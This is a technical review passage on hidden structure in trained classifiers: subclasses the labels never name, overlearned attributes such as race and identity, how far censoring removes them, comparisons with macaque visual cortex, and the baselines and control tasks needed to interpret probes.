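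Variation within a category can also remain elsewhere in the network when the last layer collapses. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) compares maps of the connections among units in each layer, modelled on the maps neuroscientists make from brain scans. Late in training, these maps became more variable within a category while the last-layer representations converged.

### Ten categories from five labels

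Even a network that has collapsed by the usual measures retains small differences between images with the same label. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested whether those differences are noise. They paired the ten categories of CIFAR-10 by index number rather than meaning, so that airplanes shared a label with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it made no training errors, and checked that the first two properties of collapse had appeared.

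They first measured the average squared distance between representations of each pair of original categories. Airplanes stayed closer to each other than to dogs, whereas complete collapse would have made the two distances equal. The distinction between the ten original categories formed early in training, before the merged labels drew the pairs together, and was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training images.

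To see the remaining differences, Yang and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that plots each representation as a point on a flat map, keeping close neighbours close where possible. It adjusts for how densely points are packed, so it can reveal a gap that is tiny compared with the distance between merged classes. When they mapped each merged class separately, its two original categories appeared as distinct clusters.

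They then applied k-means to the points in each map. This algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. With $k = 2$ in each of five merged classes, it produced ten groups. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these groups from the network's original representations rather than from the flattened maps. They tested the probe on new images against the true CIFAR-10 categories, using whichever matching of groups to categories gave the best result.

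The probe was right more than 93 per cent of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Guessing between the two members of a merged class would be right about half the time. The probe's accuracy is strong evidence that the network had encoded the true categories. t-SNE can draw clusters where none exist, but such clusters would not have predicted the true categories of new images.

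They also tried the reverse, randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 category in two to make 20 labels. The network's representations first formed ten clusters, and although the network later separated the arbitrary halves, traces of the original ten were still visible at the end. The images therefore influence the representations whether the labels are too coarse or too fine.

Yang and colleagues proved that separation can arise in a much simpler network with one hidden layer. The data form four round Gaussian clouds of points, centred in perpendicular directions. Two clouds have the label +1 and the other two have −1. After training, two points from the same cloud have much more similar representations than two points from different clouds with the same label. Because the initial weights are random, some hidden units happen to respond positively to the first cloud and negatively to the second.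 Training strengthens the positive response at an accelerating rate and only weakens the negative one, so those units keep responding differently to the two clouds. The random variation of individual points affects these units much less.

This theorem requires far more input dimensions than training examples. It also applies after a set number of training steps, while the hidden units' responses are still small, so it explains how separation can begin but not why it persists through collapse.

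### When subclasses resemble each other

Yang and colleagues found that ResNets and DenseNets separated the merged categories. The last layer of VGG, an older design, did not separate them even early in training, and the researchers don't know why. The strength of the effect also varied with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

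The choice of categories matters more for discovery. An airplane looks nothing like a dog, so learning the two separately may be easier for a network than learning something they share. Most labels that people use group similar things, so Yang and colleagues turned to CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories are officially grouped into 20 superclasses of five. After training on the superclass labels alone, the network mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept them apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When the researchers merged the same 100 categories at random instead, the subclasses separated much better.

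In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) report a similar pattern in a larger study of BREEDS, a set of ImageNet categories arranged so that members of a superclass share visual features. They trained networks on superclass labels, clustered new images within each superclass, and scored how well the clusters matched the true subclasses, from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The scores for natural superclasses were low, though above zero. Shuffling the subclasses among 13 superclasses raised the scores substantially. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that when the members of a superclass have little in common, a network's simplest strategy may be to learn separate features for each subclass.

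Their comparison of layers may help explain the VGG result. In their VGG network, clusters matched the true subclasses best at the first of three fully connected layers near the end, while in a ResNet the best match was at the last layer examined. Yang and colleagues looked only at VGG's last representation and may have missed structure in earlier layers. Vision Transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, produced worse clusters than ResNets, so success with ResNets does not guarantee success with other networks.

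A layer may contain a subclass distinction that a linear probe can learn from labeled examples, even if the layer's representations do not form separate clusters. When Nguyen and Kornblith trained a linear probe on subclass labels, its accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, but the quality of the clusters did not. Clustering also depends on the training method. On unfamiliar image datasets, label smoothing and dropout could improve it, even though label smoothing removes information about similarities from the scores for the original categories.

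The most worrying result for anyone seeking new categories comes from Nguyen and Kornblith, who trained the same kind of network from different random seeds and compared how the resulting networks grouped images. The clusters from each run matched the true subclasses about equally well but often contained different images. Agreement between runs was much better in the last few layers of networks trained on shuffled superclasses. If two networks trained on natural superclasses divide apples differently, neither division is reliable evidence that apples come in two kinds.

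Both studies also relied on already knowing the subclasses. Yang and colleagues set $k = 2$ because they had merged pairs, and Nguyen and Kornblith based the number of clusters on the known number of subclasses, though they also tried up to ten times as many. Both studies then compared the clusters with categories that people had already named. The experiments show that a classifier can encode subclasses absent from its labels, but a researcher looking for an unknown subclass would not know the right number of groups or have correct answers to compare them with.

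### Subclasses with unequal error rates

A natural subclass that a classifier recognises less reliably than the rest of its category should leave a trace in the last layer, even if it resembles the rest. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, studied hidden stratification, in which a classifier with high overall accuracy performs badly on an unlabelled subclass. Suppose the fruit network recognises 95 per cent of red apples but only 70 per cent of green ones. With equal numbers of red and green apples, someone who knew only which apples the network got right could guess "red" for those and "green" for the others, and be correct 62.5 per cent of the time. Since the network's answer depends entirely on its last representation, that representation must contain at least this much information about colour.

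The larger the gap in accuracy, the more separable the subclasses must be. But this argument shows only that easy examples differ from hard ones. A cluster of hard examples might contain blurred photographs of every variety, and we would need further evidence to show that they were a natural kind.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes a simple model in which easy and hard subgroups need different decision rules. Each input has a core feature $z_c$, such as the shape of a bird, and a spurious feature $z_s$, such as the background. The core feature averages $\mu_c$ for one label and $-\mu_c$ for the other. In the easy subgroup the spurious feature follows the label in the same way, but in the hard subgroup its sign is reversed. If both features scatter normally with the same variance, the best weights on $(z_s, z_c)$ are

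$$w_{\text{easy}} \propto (\mu_s, \mu_c), \qquad w_{\text{hard}} \propto (-\mu_s, \mu_c)$$

With $\mu_s = 2$, $\mu_c = 1$ and a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for the easy subgroup correctly classifies 98.7 per cent of that subgroup but only 9 per cent of the hard one. If hard examples are rare, a classifier can use that rule and still have high overall accuracy.

Sohoni and colleagues developed a method called George to find such subclasses. It trains an ordinary classifier, reduces the dimensionality of its final representations, and clusters the examples within each labelled category separately. Unlike the k-means step in the CIFAR-10 experiment, it sets the number of clusters automatically, by comparing how close examples are to their own cluster and to other clusters. Because common clustering methods often missed small groups, it also divides the data more finely and discards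 divisions that seem spurious.

The researchers tested it on image collections whose difficult subclasses they already knew. One task was to separate land birds from water birds when 95 per cent of each appeared against its usual background. Others were to identify blond hair, to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, and to separate digits below 5 from the rest after removing 95 per cent of the 8s. In the table, precision is the share of the best-matching cluster that belonged to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that fell in that cluster.

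| Difficult subclass | Share of its labelled category | Training runs that found it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Benign lesions that needed histopathology | 23% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The clusters captured most of each subclass, but some also included many examples from outside it. The cluster for blond men had about six other people for every blond man. Retraining the classifiers to do well on their worst cluster still raised accuracy on the worst true subclass from 63.3 to 76.2 per cent for birds and from 40.3 to 53.7 per cent for hair colour. With the true subclass labels, the same retraining method reached 89.3 per cent for hair colour.

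Sohoni and colleagues also looked for blond men in the representations of a network trained on a large, general image collection, and found a cluster with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.68. The blond-hair classifier had learned something about this subclass, but the general network separated it far more cleanly. For birds, digits and skin lesions, however, the full method worked better with representations from the classifier trained on the task itself.

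In some runs the method found groups the researchers were not looking for. It split the digit 7 into two handwriting styles in 60 per cent of runs. In 70 per cent of runs on skin lesions, it divided benign images without a coloured patch into separate clusters. In one cluster, at least 77 per cent of the images came from lesions that had required histopathology, a laboratory examination of tissue, compared with less than 7 per cent in each of the others.

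This is closer to discovery than recovering merged CIFAR-10 categories, because neither the labels nor the analysts specified the split. Still, it is best described as a rediscovery, because the dataset already recorded which lesions had needed histopathology, and clinicians had found those cases difficult. The classifier also performed worse on those lesions, so the split is what we would expect from the argument about unequal errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, Yang and colleagues found that subclasses could separate even when the classifier was equally accurate on both.

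### Training a network to invent subclasses

Clustering recovers the subclasses a network has learned in ordinary training, which may be fewer than it could learn. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) reviews evidence that networks often classify broad categories better when they train on narrower ones, which suggests that coarse labels don't always lead a network to learn every useful subclass. Coarse labels can also change how a network organises its categories. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories with one trained from scratch on four broad classes derived from the first network's representations. The four classes overlapped in the first network but occupied separate regions in the second, and the second network's representations were not simply a less detailed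 version of the first's.

A more direct approach is to let the network form subclasses during training. In *Subclass Distillation*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) wanted to improve distillation for teachers with only two categories, whose scores give a student little information. To illustrate what class scores leave out, they took a close-up of a horse's head and searched for images that a network trained on CIFAR-10 scored similarly. The nearest images were all horses, but the first other close-up ranked only fifth. When they compared last-layer representations instead, all the nearest images were close-ups.

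Their teacher has several outputs for each labelled category. It applies the softmax to all of them and adds up the probabilities within each category:

$$p_c = \sum_{k=1}^{s} p_{c,k}$$

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the total $p_c$, so the labels do not determine how the teacher divides a category among its $s$ subclasses, and it could assign every apple to the same one. To prevent this, Müller and colleagues added a second loss that rewards the teacher for giving different images in a batch different patterns of scores.

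The researchers combined airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer from CIFAR-10 into one category and the other five classes into another. The teacher received only these two labels but had five subclass outputs for each. After training, they matched its subclasses to the original ten classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on two categories | Accuracy on ten categories |
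|---|---|---|
| Ten labels | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Two labels, subclass outputs | 94.2% | 39.3% |
| Two labels, subclass outputs and second loss | 94.2% | 64.6% |

A teacher that identified the two categories perfectly but guessed at random within them would score 20 per cent, so the teacher's subclasses reflected the original categories even without the second loss. Adding that loss made them match much more closely, although the teacher still confused cats, birds and deer. The 39.3 per cent result is better evidence about ordinary classifiers, because that network was trained only on the labels. It does not measure everything the network encoded, since some of the subclass outputs fell out of use during training.

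The invented subclasses helped train a smaller student network. It scored 89.1 per cent on the two categories when trained on the original labels alone, 90.1 per cent with ordinary distillation, and about 91.4 per cent when it copied the subclass probabilities from the best of three teachers. That matches the 91.3 per cent it achieved when trained on all ten true labels. The researchers estimated that the teacher's subclasses added 0.94 bits of information per image to the single bit in the original label.

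Müller and colleagues also knew the correct number of subclasses when they chose how many to use. Their second loss pushes the teacher to use every subclass about equally, which suits CIFAR-10, where all ten categories are the same size. The method would be less suited to an uncommon subclass, such as the digit 8 in Sohoni and colleagues' experiment, because the teacher could reduce the loss more easily by splitting a common subclass in two.

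## Attributes the labels never mention

Some attributes, unlike subclasses, cut across all the labelled categories, such as the phone that took each fruit photograph. Song and Shmatikov set a strict standard for these: the attribute must be neither a finer nor a coarser version of the labels, and must not correlate with them.

Some reports of unlabelled structure don't meet this standard. *TractoGraphVLM* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts nerve fibres from brain scans into 78 named bundles. Every bundle belongs to one broad family, such as the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, so the training labels determined each fibre's family without naming it. Linear probes on the classifier's encoder identified the family with 90.8 per cent accuracy.

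Song and Shmatikov tested classifiers of faces, scenes, text and medical records. For each one, they trained a second model to infer an attribute from the classifier's last representation, and compared this model with always guessing the most common answer.

| Label the classifier learned | Attribute inferred | Most common answer | Inferred from representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
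| Gender | Identity, among 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score in a review | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Patient's mortality index above zero | Age range | 16.0% | 32.5% |

Several of these attributes are finer versions of the label. A kitchen is always indoors, and each person in the face collection has one gender label, so identity divides the two genders into subclasses. Song and Shmatikov nevertheless report almost no correlation in these cases, using a measure called Cramér's V. Its standard formula is

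$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(r,k)-1}}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far two variables depart from independence, $n$ is the number of examples, and $r$ and $k$ are the numbers of categories. $V$ is 1 when the attribute determines a two-way label. They list 0.044 for identity and 0.052 for 365 types of scene. These values are close to $1/\sqrt{499}$ and $1/\sqrt{364}$, which is what the formula gives if one divides by the larger number of categories instead of the smaller. If that is what happened, the correlation between gender and race rises from 0.035 to only about 0.07, but the one between age and the mortality index rises from 0.149 to about 0.42. Race is therefore their best example of an attribute unrelated to the labels.

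The identity result is still striking. Someone who knew only the gender could name the right person at most 2.8 per cent of the time, twice the rate from always giving the most common answer, so the representation held far more information than the gender label.

### What the race result establishes

The race experiment used about 23,000 small photographs of faces. A neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, trained on roughly 9,000 labelled faces, inferred race. A network of that size can find patterns that a linear probe would miss, so its success does not show that the encoder represented race in any simple way.

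Song and Shmatikov also did not try to infer race from an untrained encoder, whose random layers may preserve much of the picture. In their closest comparison, they fine-tuned the gender classifier's early layers to recognise race. With 2 per cent as many faces as the original training set, the fine-tuned network was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same faces. With 10 per cent as many, the advantage was 2.2 points. Learning gender had apparently made the early layers more useful for recognising race, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the 62.2 per cent came from training. The scene classifier is even harder to interpret because its early layers had already been trained on ImageNet's object labels.

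Another experiment used gender classifiers that were each trained on faces of a single race, and tested how accurately race could be inferred from their representations of White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. The accuracy was 62.0 per cent for classifiers trained on White faces, 62.0 for Black, 60.9 for Asian and 60.8 for Indian. These classifiers had no examples of how races differ in their training data, yet race could be inferred from their representations almost as accurately as from those of a classifier trained on all four races.

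Song and Shmatikov suspect that complex training data produce features more general than the task requires. When they trained gender classifiers on the same number of photographs of either 50 or 500 people, the representations learned from 500 people moved further from their random starting point. They also found that the early layers of gender classifiers and race classifiers became similar very early in training.

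### Trying to remove an attribute

If an encoder needs the same features to recognise gender and race, removing race should damage its recognition of gender. Song and Shmatikov tested this with two existing methods of censoring a representation. The first, adversarial training, sets the encoder against a discriminator, a network that tries to infer the attribute $a$ from the representation $h = E(x)$:

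$$\min_{E,C}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma \ln p_D(a \mid h) - \ln p_C(y \mid h)\right]$$

The discriminator $D$ tries to make the first term large. The encoder $E$ tries to make it small, while also helping the classifier $C$ predict the label $y$. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to hiding the attribute. The second method trains the encoder to maximise

$$I(h;y) - \beta I(h;x) - \lambda I(h;a)$$

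which rewards information about the label and penalises information about the input in general and the attribute in particular. In this table, each cell gives the accuracy on the label first and on the attribute second.

| Label and attribute | No censoring | Adversarial training | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, race | 90.4%, 62.2% | 90.2%, 53.3% | 88.2%, 53.3% |
| Gender, identity | 98.8%, 33.7% | 97.9%, 30.2% | 97.7%, 10.6% |
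| Indoor or outdoor, scene | 91.4%, 31.0% | 90.8%, 12.6% | 89.8%, 2.3% |

Some of the information about race that censoring seemed to remove was still present but harder to extract. Song and Shmatikov trained a new network to recognise race from the photographs, then trained a small model to convert the censored representations into the new network's representations. For representations censored by adversarial training, this conversion raised the accuracy of inferring race from 53.3 to 59.4 per cent. The small model received only the censored representations, so whatever it recovered must still have been in them.

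"Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes" concludes that censoring cannot suppress overlearned attributes, which is too strong for the scene classifier. Always guessing the most common scene type was right 1.4 per cent of the time, and knowing whether the scene was indoors could at most double that, to 2.8 per cent. After the information penalty, accuracy at identifying the scene type was 2.3 per cent, and conversion raised it only to 3.1 per cent. The penalty had removed almost everything beyond the label, and it lowered accuracy on the label by 1.6 points.

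Censoring early layers sometimes did much more damage. Removing identity from the first layer with $\gamma = 1$ lowered gender accuracy by 45 points, to chance. With $\gamma = 0.5$, accuracy fell by less than two points, although the censored layer was no longer a useful starting point for recognising identity. The larger drop may therefore be due more to poorly balanced adversarial training than to a real dependence of gender on identity. Censoring also requires a list of attributes and training examples that show them, so it cannot protect an attribute that nobody has thought of.

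### Position and size in networks and visual cortex

Work on vision gives stronger evidence that training can make unlabelled attributes easier to read. In the macaque brain, visual signals pass through a series of areas including V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Cells in later areas respond to larger parts of the scene, and their responses to an object depend less on where it is. A common view was that IT retains the object's category and discards its position.

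In *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream*, Yamins (2025) presents experiments that he, Hong, Majaj and DiCarlo published in 2016. They trained a network only to name object categories and tested how well simple decoders could estimate other properties from its representations. Estimates of horizontal position improved during training, although the network had to give the same answer wherever the object appeared. These estimates also improved from each layer to the next, as did estimates of size and rotation.

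They found the same pattern in recordings from monkeys that viewed objects against complex backgrounds. For every property they tested, decoders that used IT did better than those that used V4 or a model of V1. They extrapolated that matching human judgements would take about 700 recording sites in IT, averaged over the tasks, whereas most estimates for V4 ranged from thousands of sites to millions.

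The order reversed for simple patches of stripes, whose position and orientation were easiest to decode from the V1 model. This is probably because the position of a striped patch is already obvious from the raw image. Finding a plane against a cluttered landscape requires features that distinguish planes from landscapes, which a network learns when it is trained on categories. Its later layers can then express the plane's position in a form that a simple decoder can use.

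In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents*, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained some networks on spatial properties and others on categories, and both kinds learned similar representations. Networks represented a property they weren't trained on better when it varied in the training data, although one might have expected them to learn to ignore it. So a network trained on images with apples in every part of the frame would encode position better than one trained on images with apples always in the centre.

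In a more recent experiment, reported in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) trained three monkeys to match pictures to one of eight objects, including a dog, a car and an apple. The objects appeared at random positions, sizes and angles, and the monkeys earned rewards only for choosing the right object. The researchers then recorded from IT while these monkeys and three untrained ones passively viewed images.

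Linear decoders estimated vertical and horizontal position 21 per cent more accurately from the trained monkeys' recordings. Accuracy improved by 34 per cent for distance from the centre of gaze and 50 per cent for size, but did not change significantly for rotation. Sörensen and colleagues also trained many artificial networks on the objects and selected those whose changes matched IT on three measures of object recognition. These networks also best predicted the improvements in position and size. The study compared different animals rather than the same animals before and after training, so some of the difference between the groups could have existed from the start.

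Even simple visual properties can remain in the last stages of visual processing. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that orientation can be decoded in macaques all the way from V1 to IT. The parts of IT that responded to orientation were not selective for complex objects, and units in the top layers of artificial networks behaved the same way.

### When training suppresses irrelevant features

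Experiments with simpler images gave nearly the opposite result. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) created images in which they controlled every feature. In one set, each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In another, each image showed a large letter made of many copies of a small one. They trained networks to recognise one feature while the others varied independently of it, then fitted linear decoders for every feature.

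They also decoded from untrained networks and found much of the information already there. Colour could be read perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, and shape was easier to read than texture. They could identify both the large and the small letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing.

Training made the labelled feature easier to decode wherever there was room for improvement. It made the irrelevant features harder to decode than before training, though accuracy stayed above chance. In AlexNet, this drop in accuracy grew through the final layers. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed two of those layers to 29 units for the coloured shapes, which may have left little room for irrelevant features. They suggest studying the effect of width in later work.

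Training could make a feature harder to decode even when it predicted the label perfectly. When every shape had its own colour, a network could use either feature to predict the label. The trained AlexNet encoded colour almost perfectly, but in some layers shape was harder to decode than in the untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the network favoured shape. In both cases it favoured the feature that had been easier to decode before training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a follow-up with similar images, reports more such biases.

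These results are compatible with those on position and size. Colour in a simple image, like the position of a striped patch, is readable near the input, so later layers can make it only slightly more readable but could make it much less so. The position of an object in a cluttered scene starts out hard to read, so training can improve its readability more. Whether training makes an unlabelled attribute easier or harder to read therefore depends partly on how readable it was beforehand.

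A feature can also lose prominence without disappearing. *IRIS* (2026) tested vision transformers with striped images. In some layers, the stripes' orientation no longer determined which images had similar representations, probably because other features had become more important, but a linear decoder could still recover it.

### Three explanations and how to separate them

A classifier may encode an unlabelled attribute because it helps with the task, because it is a by-product of general features, or because it passes through from the input. An attribute can help with the task even when it is statistically unrelated to the label. Suppose that apples have a redness of 1 and oranges −1, and that two phones each photograph equal numbers of both fruits. One phone adds 1 to the redness of every photograph, and the other subtracts 1. The recorded redness is then 2 or 0 for apples and 0 or −2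 for oranges. A classifier that used only redness would have to guess when the redness was 0, and would be right 75 per cent of the time. If it could also identify the phone, perhaps from the sharpness of the image, it could correct the redness and always be right.

In the second case, the network learns features such as edges and textures because they help with the label, and those features happen to reveal the attribute as well. In the third, the layers simply fail to remove something that was already readable. Three experiments can distinguish the explanations:

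| Explanation | Trained encoder compared with an untrained one | Attribute kept constant during training | Attribute removed from the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the task | Easier to read | Improvement disappears | Accuracy on the label falls |
| By-product | Easier to read | Improvement remains | Accuracy on the label holds |
| Passes through | No easier to read | Makes no difference | Accuracy on the label holds |

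The last test works only if the removal leaves the rest of the representation intact. More than one explanation can also be true, since an attribute may pass through the early layers and then become easier to read in later ones.

The classifiers trained on a single race provide the second test for race. Race did not vary in their training images, so distinguishing races could not have helped them classify gender, yet the accuracy of predicting race from their features fell by less than 1.5 points. The race information could therefore be a by-product of learning gender, or it could have passed through from the images. The fine-tuning results favour a by-product, at least in the early layers, but only an untrained encoder could show how much race information was there without any training. Skin tone and face shape also vary within each race, so features that help with gender could reveal race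 even if the network never learned racial categories.

Networks cannot merely be passing along position in cluttered scenes, because it became easier to read during training. Xie and colleagues found that variation in the training images helps networks represent a property. This suggests that position is useful to the task, or at least that networks learn it by learning to handle changes in it. A more direct test would be to remove position from a trained network and measure the effect on classification. The colours and shapes that Hermann and Lampinen studied fit the third explanation best, since they were present before training, which weakened them.

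An attribute's complexity also affects which explanation can apply. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a network strings of 32 binary digits. The first half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The second half contained a hard feature, which depended on whether two digits were the same or different. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80 per cent of the time and the hard feature agreed 90 per cent of the time.

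Decoders could recover the easy feature fairly well even when it had nothing to do with the label, and individual digits from an irrelevant half about 80 per cent of the time. They could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders with eight times as many examples as the network had trained on did little better. Simple attributes may therefore remain in a representation even if they don't help the network predict its labels. An unknown quantity that takes substantial computation to extract is likely to be there only if it did help, and even then may be missing if something easier worked almost as well.

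## Testing for a suspected structure with probes

A photograph of an apple already contains the apple's colour, and by the data-processing inequality a network's representation $h$ cannot hold more information about that colour than the pixels do. Reading the colour from $h$ with a probe is therefore not enough to conclude that the network has learned about colour.

A network's representation often holds exactly as much information as its input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show this for BERT, a language model that computes a list of numbers for each word in a sentence. If no two sentences produce the same numbers, someone could in principle work back from the numbers to the sentence, so BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, a fruit network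 that gives every photograph a slightly different $h$ keeps all the photograph's information about colour, even when neural collapse has made the differences tiny, and so does an untrained network with random weights.

If a network has learned about colour, training must have made colour easier for a probe to read. A probe's accuracy therefore means little until we compare it with the accuracy of the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

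### What each baseline rules out

Suppose that a linear probe tries to tell red apples from green ones in new photographs. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Representation from the trained network | 90% |
| Raw pixels | 85% |
| Representation from an untrained network of the same design | 80% |
| Nothing (it always guesses the more common colour) | 60% |

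Always guessing the more common colour is right 60 per cent of the time. The probe does better, so it uses information besides the proportions of red and green in the collection. A probe on raw pixels also beats the guess, so we can't learn anything about the network from this comparison.

The probe scored 10 points higher on the trained network than on the untrained one, so the design of the layers alone did not make colour this readable. It also scored 5 points higher on the trained network than on the pixels, so the network did not merely pass colour on unchanged. In this example, the random layers made colour harder to read than it was in the pixels, and training more than made up for that. A researcher who compared only the two networks would report a gain of 10 points, twice the improvement over the pixels.

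A gain of 5 points could also be due to chance. With 400 test photographs, the standard errors of the two accuracies are about 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the difference is only about twice its own standard error. The linear probe on pixels may also be at a disadvantage. It has 30,000 weights to fit for a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, compared with 64 for the probe on 64 numbers, and with a few hundred apples to learn from it will fit many coincidences. More apples, or a penalty on large weights, might raise the pixel probe's accuracy above 85 per cent and remove the gain.

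### Number detectors that needed no training

Song and Shmatikov's study of overlearning lacked the untrained baseline, and a dispute about counting shows how much that can matter. In 2019 Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported that a network trained only to classify objects had units tuned to number (*Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*). When they showed it images of dots, some units responded most strongly to a particular number of dots and less strongly to numbers further away, much as some neurons in monkeys do. They also varied the appearance of the dots to rule out units that were responding to something like total area instead of number. None of the training labels were about number, so the units looked like structure the network had picked up while learning about objects.

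Two years later, in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Kim and colleagues found number-selective units in a network whose weights were still random. The responses of these units were enough to tell which of two images had more dots. Kim and colleagues traced the tuning to earlier units whose responses rise or fall steadily as the number of dots increases. When a later unit adds responses of both kinds, the total can peak at an intermediate number.

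In a made-up example, one early unit responds to $n$ dots with $1-e^{-n/4}$, which rises, and another responds with $e^{-n/16}$, which falls. Their sum is 1.16 for one dot, 1.47 for seven and 1.15 for thirty. A later unit that responds only when the sum exceeds 1.3 does not respond to one or two dots or to nineteen or more, and responds most strongly to seven. Random weights combine rising and falling units in many different proportions, so some later units will peak at other numbers.

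Although Nasr and colleagues were right that the object classifier contained number detectors, learning to classify objects was not necessary to produce them. Training could still make them sharper or more common, but showing that would require measuring the tuning in the same network before and after training. Even the untrained network has some structure, because its designers chose how its layers connect. Kim and colleagues saw their result as a possible explanation of how newborn animals could have a sense of number before any learning. The result also matters to anyone who hopes to learn about the world from a classifier, because it shows that some encoded structure doesn't come from the training data.

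### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe also learns from labelled examples, so some of its success may be its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that had to assign each word in a sentence to one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they made up a control task, in which every distinct word gets a part of speech at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "love" happens to draw "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about English grammar helps with this task, so the probe has to memorise an answer for each word. They define selectivity as

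$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn an arbitrary list nearly as well as it learns grammar, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real version of this task and 93.0 per cent on the random version. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking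 the hidden layer did.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but they were less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

A control for photographs needs the same combination of randomness and repetition. If every photograph had its own random colour label, no probe could predict the labels of new photographs, so the control could never reveal a probe that recognises individual apples. If the collection shows each apple from ten angles, the researcher could instead give each apple one random colour, train the probe on some angles and test it on the others. A probe that did well would be recognising individual apples, and it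 could do the same in the real task unless the test apples were all new.

A simple probe can miss structure that is there, which limits the obvious remedy of using the simplest probe available. For example, a network might encode red by giving two of its numbers the same sign and green by giving them opposite signs. If the four combinations of signs are equally common, a linear probe that reads only the two signs can classify at most three of them correctly, an accuracy of 75 per cent. A probe with a few hidden units could classify all four correctly.

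Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes altogether. If $T$ is the property and $q$ is the probe, then

$$I(T;h) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid h)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the representation, and $H_q$ is the probe's average cross-entropy. With red and green apples equally common, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits shows that $h$ contains at least 0.6 bits about colour, and a larger probe that reaches 0.1 shows that it contains at least 0.9. The larger probe gives the better estimate, and on this view there is no difference between finding the information and learning the task.

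The mathematics is correct, but we already know the answer it gives, because $h$ usually contains as much information about colour as the photograph does. Pimentel and colleagues agree, saying that probing for information may not be well founded and that researchers need a formal definition of ease of extraction. Until researchers agree on one, it makes sense to try probes of several sizes on the trained network, the untrained network and the raw input. If training helps only a linear probe, it has put the colour information into a simpler form. If even large probes with plenty of examples do better on the trained network, that network does processing that the probes could not easily learn.

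Their own experiments show that high accuracy can mean little when the property is easy to predict. They compared BERT with a control that discards the sentence and keeps only the word. They estimated that BERT held more information about parts of speech than the control in only five of eleven languages, because most words are nearly always the same part of speech. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12 per cent.

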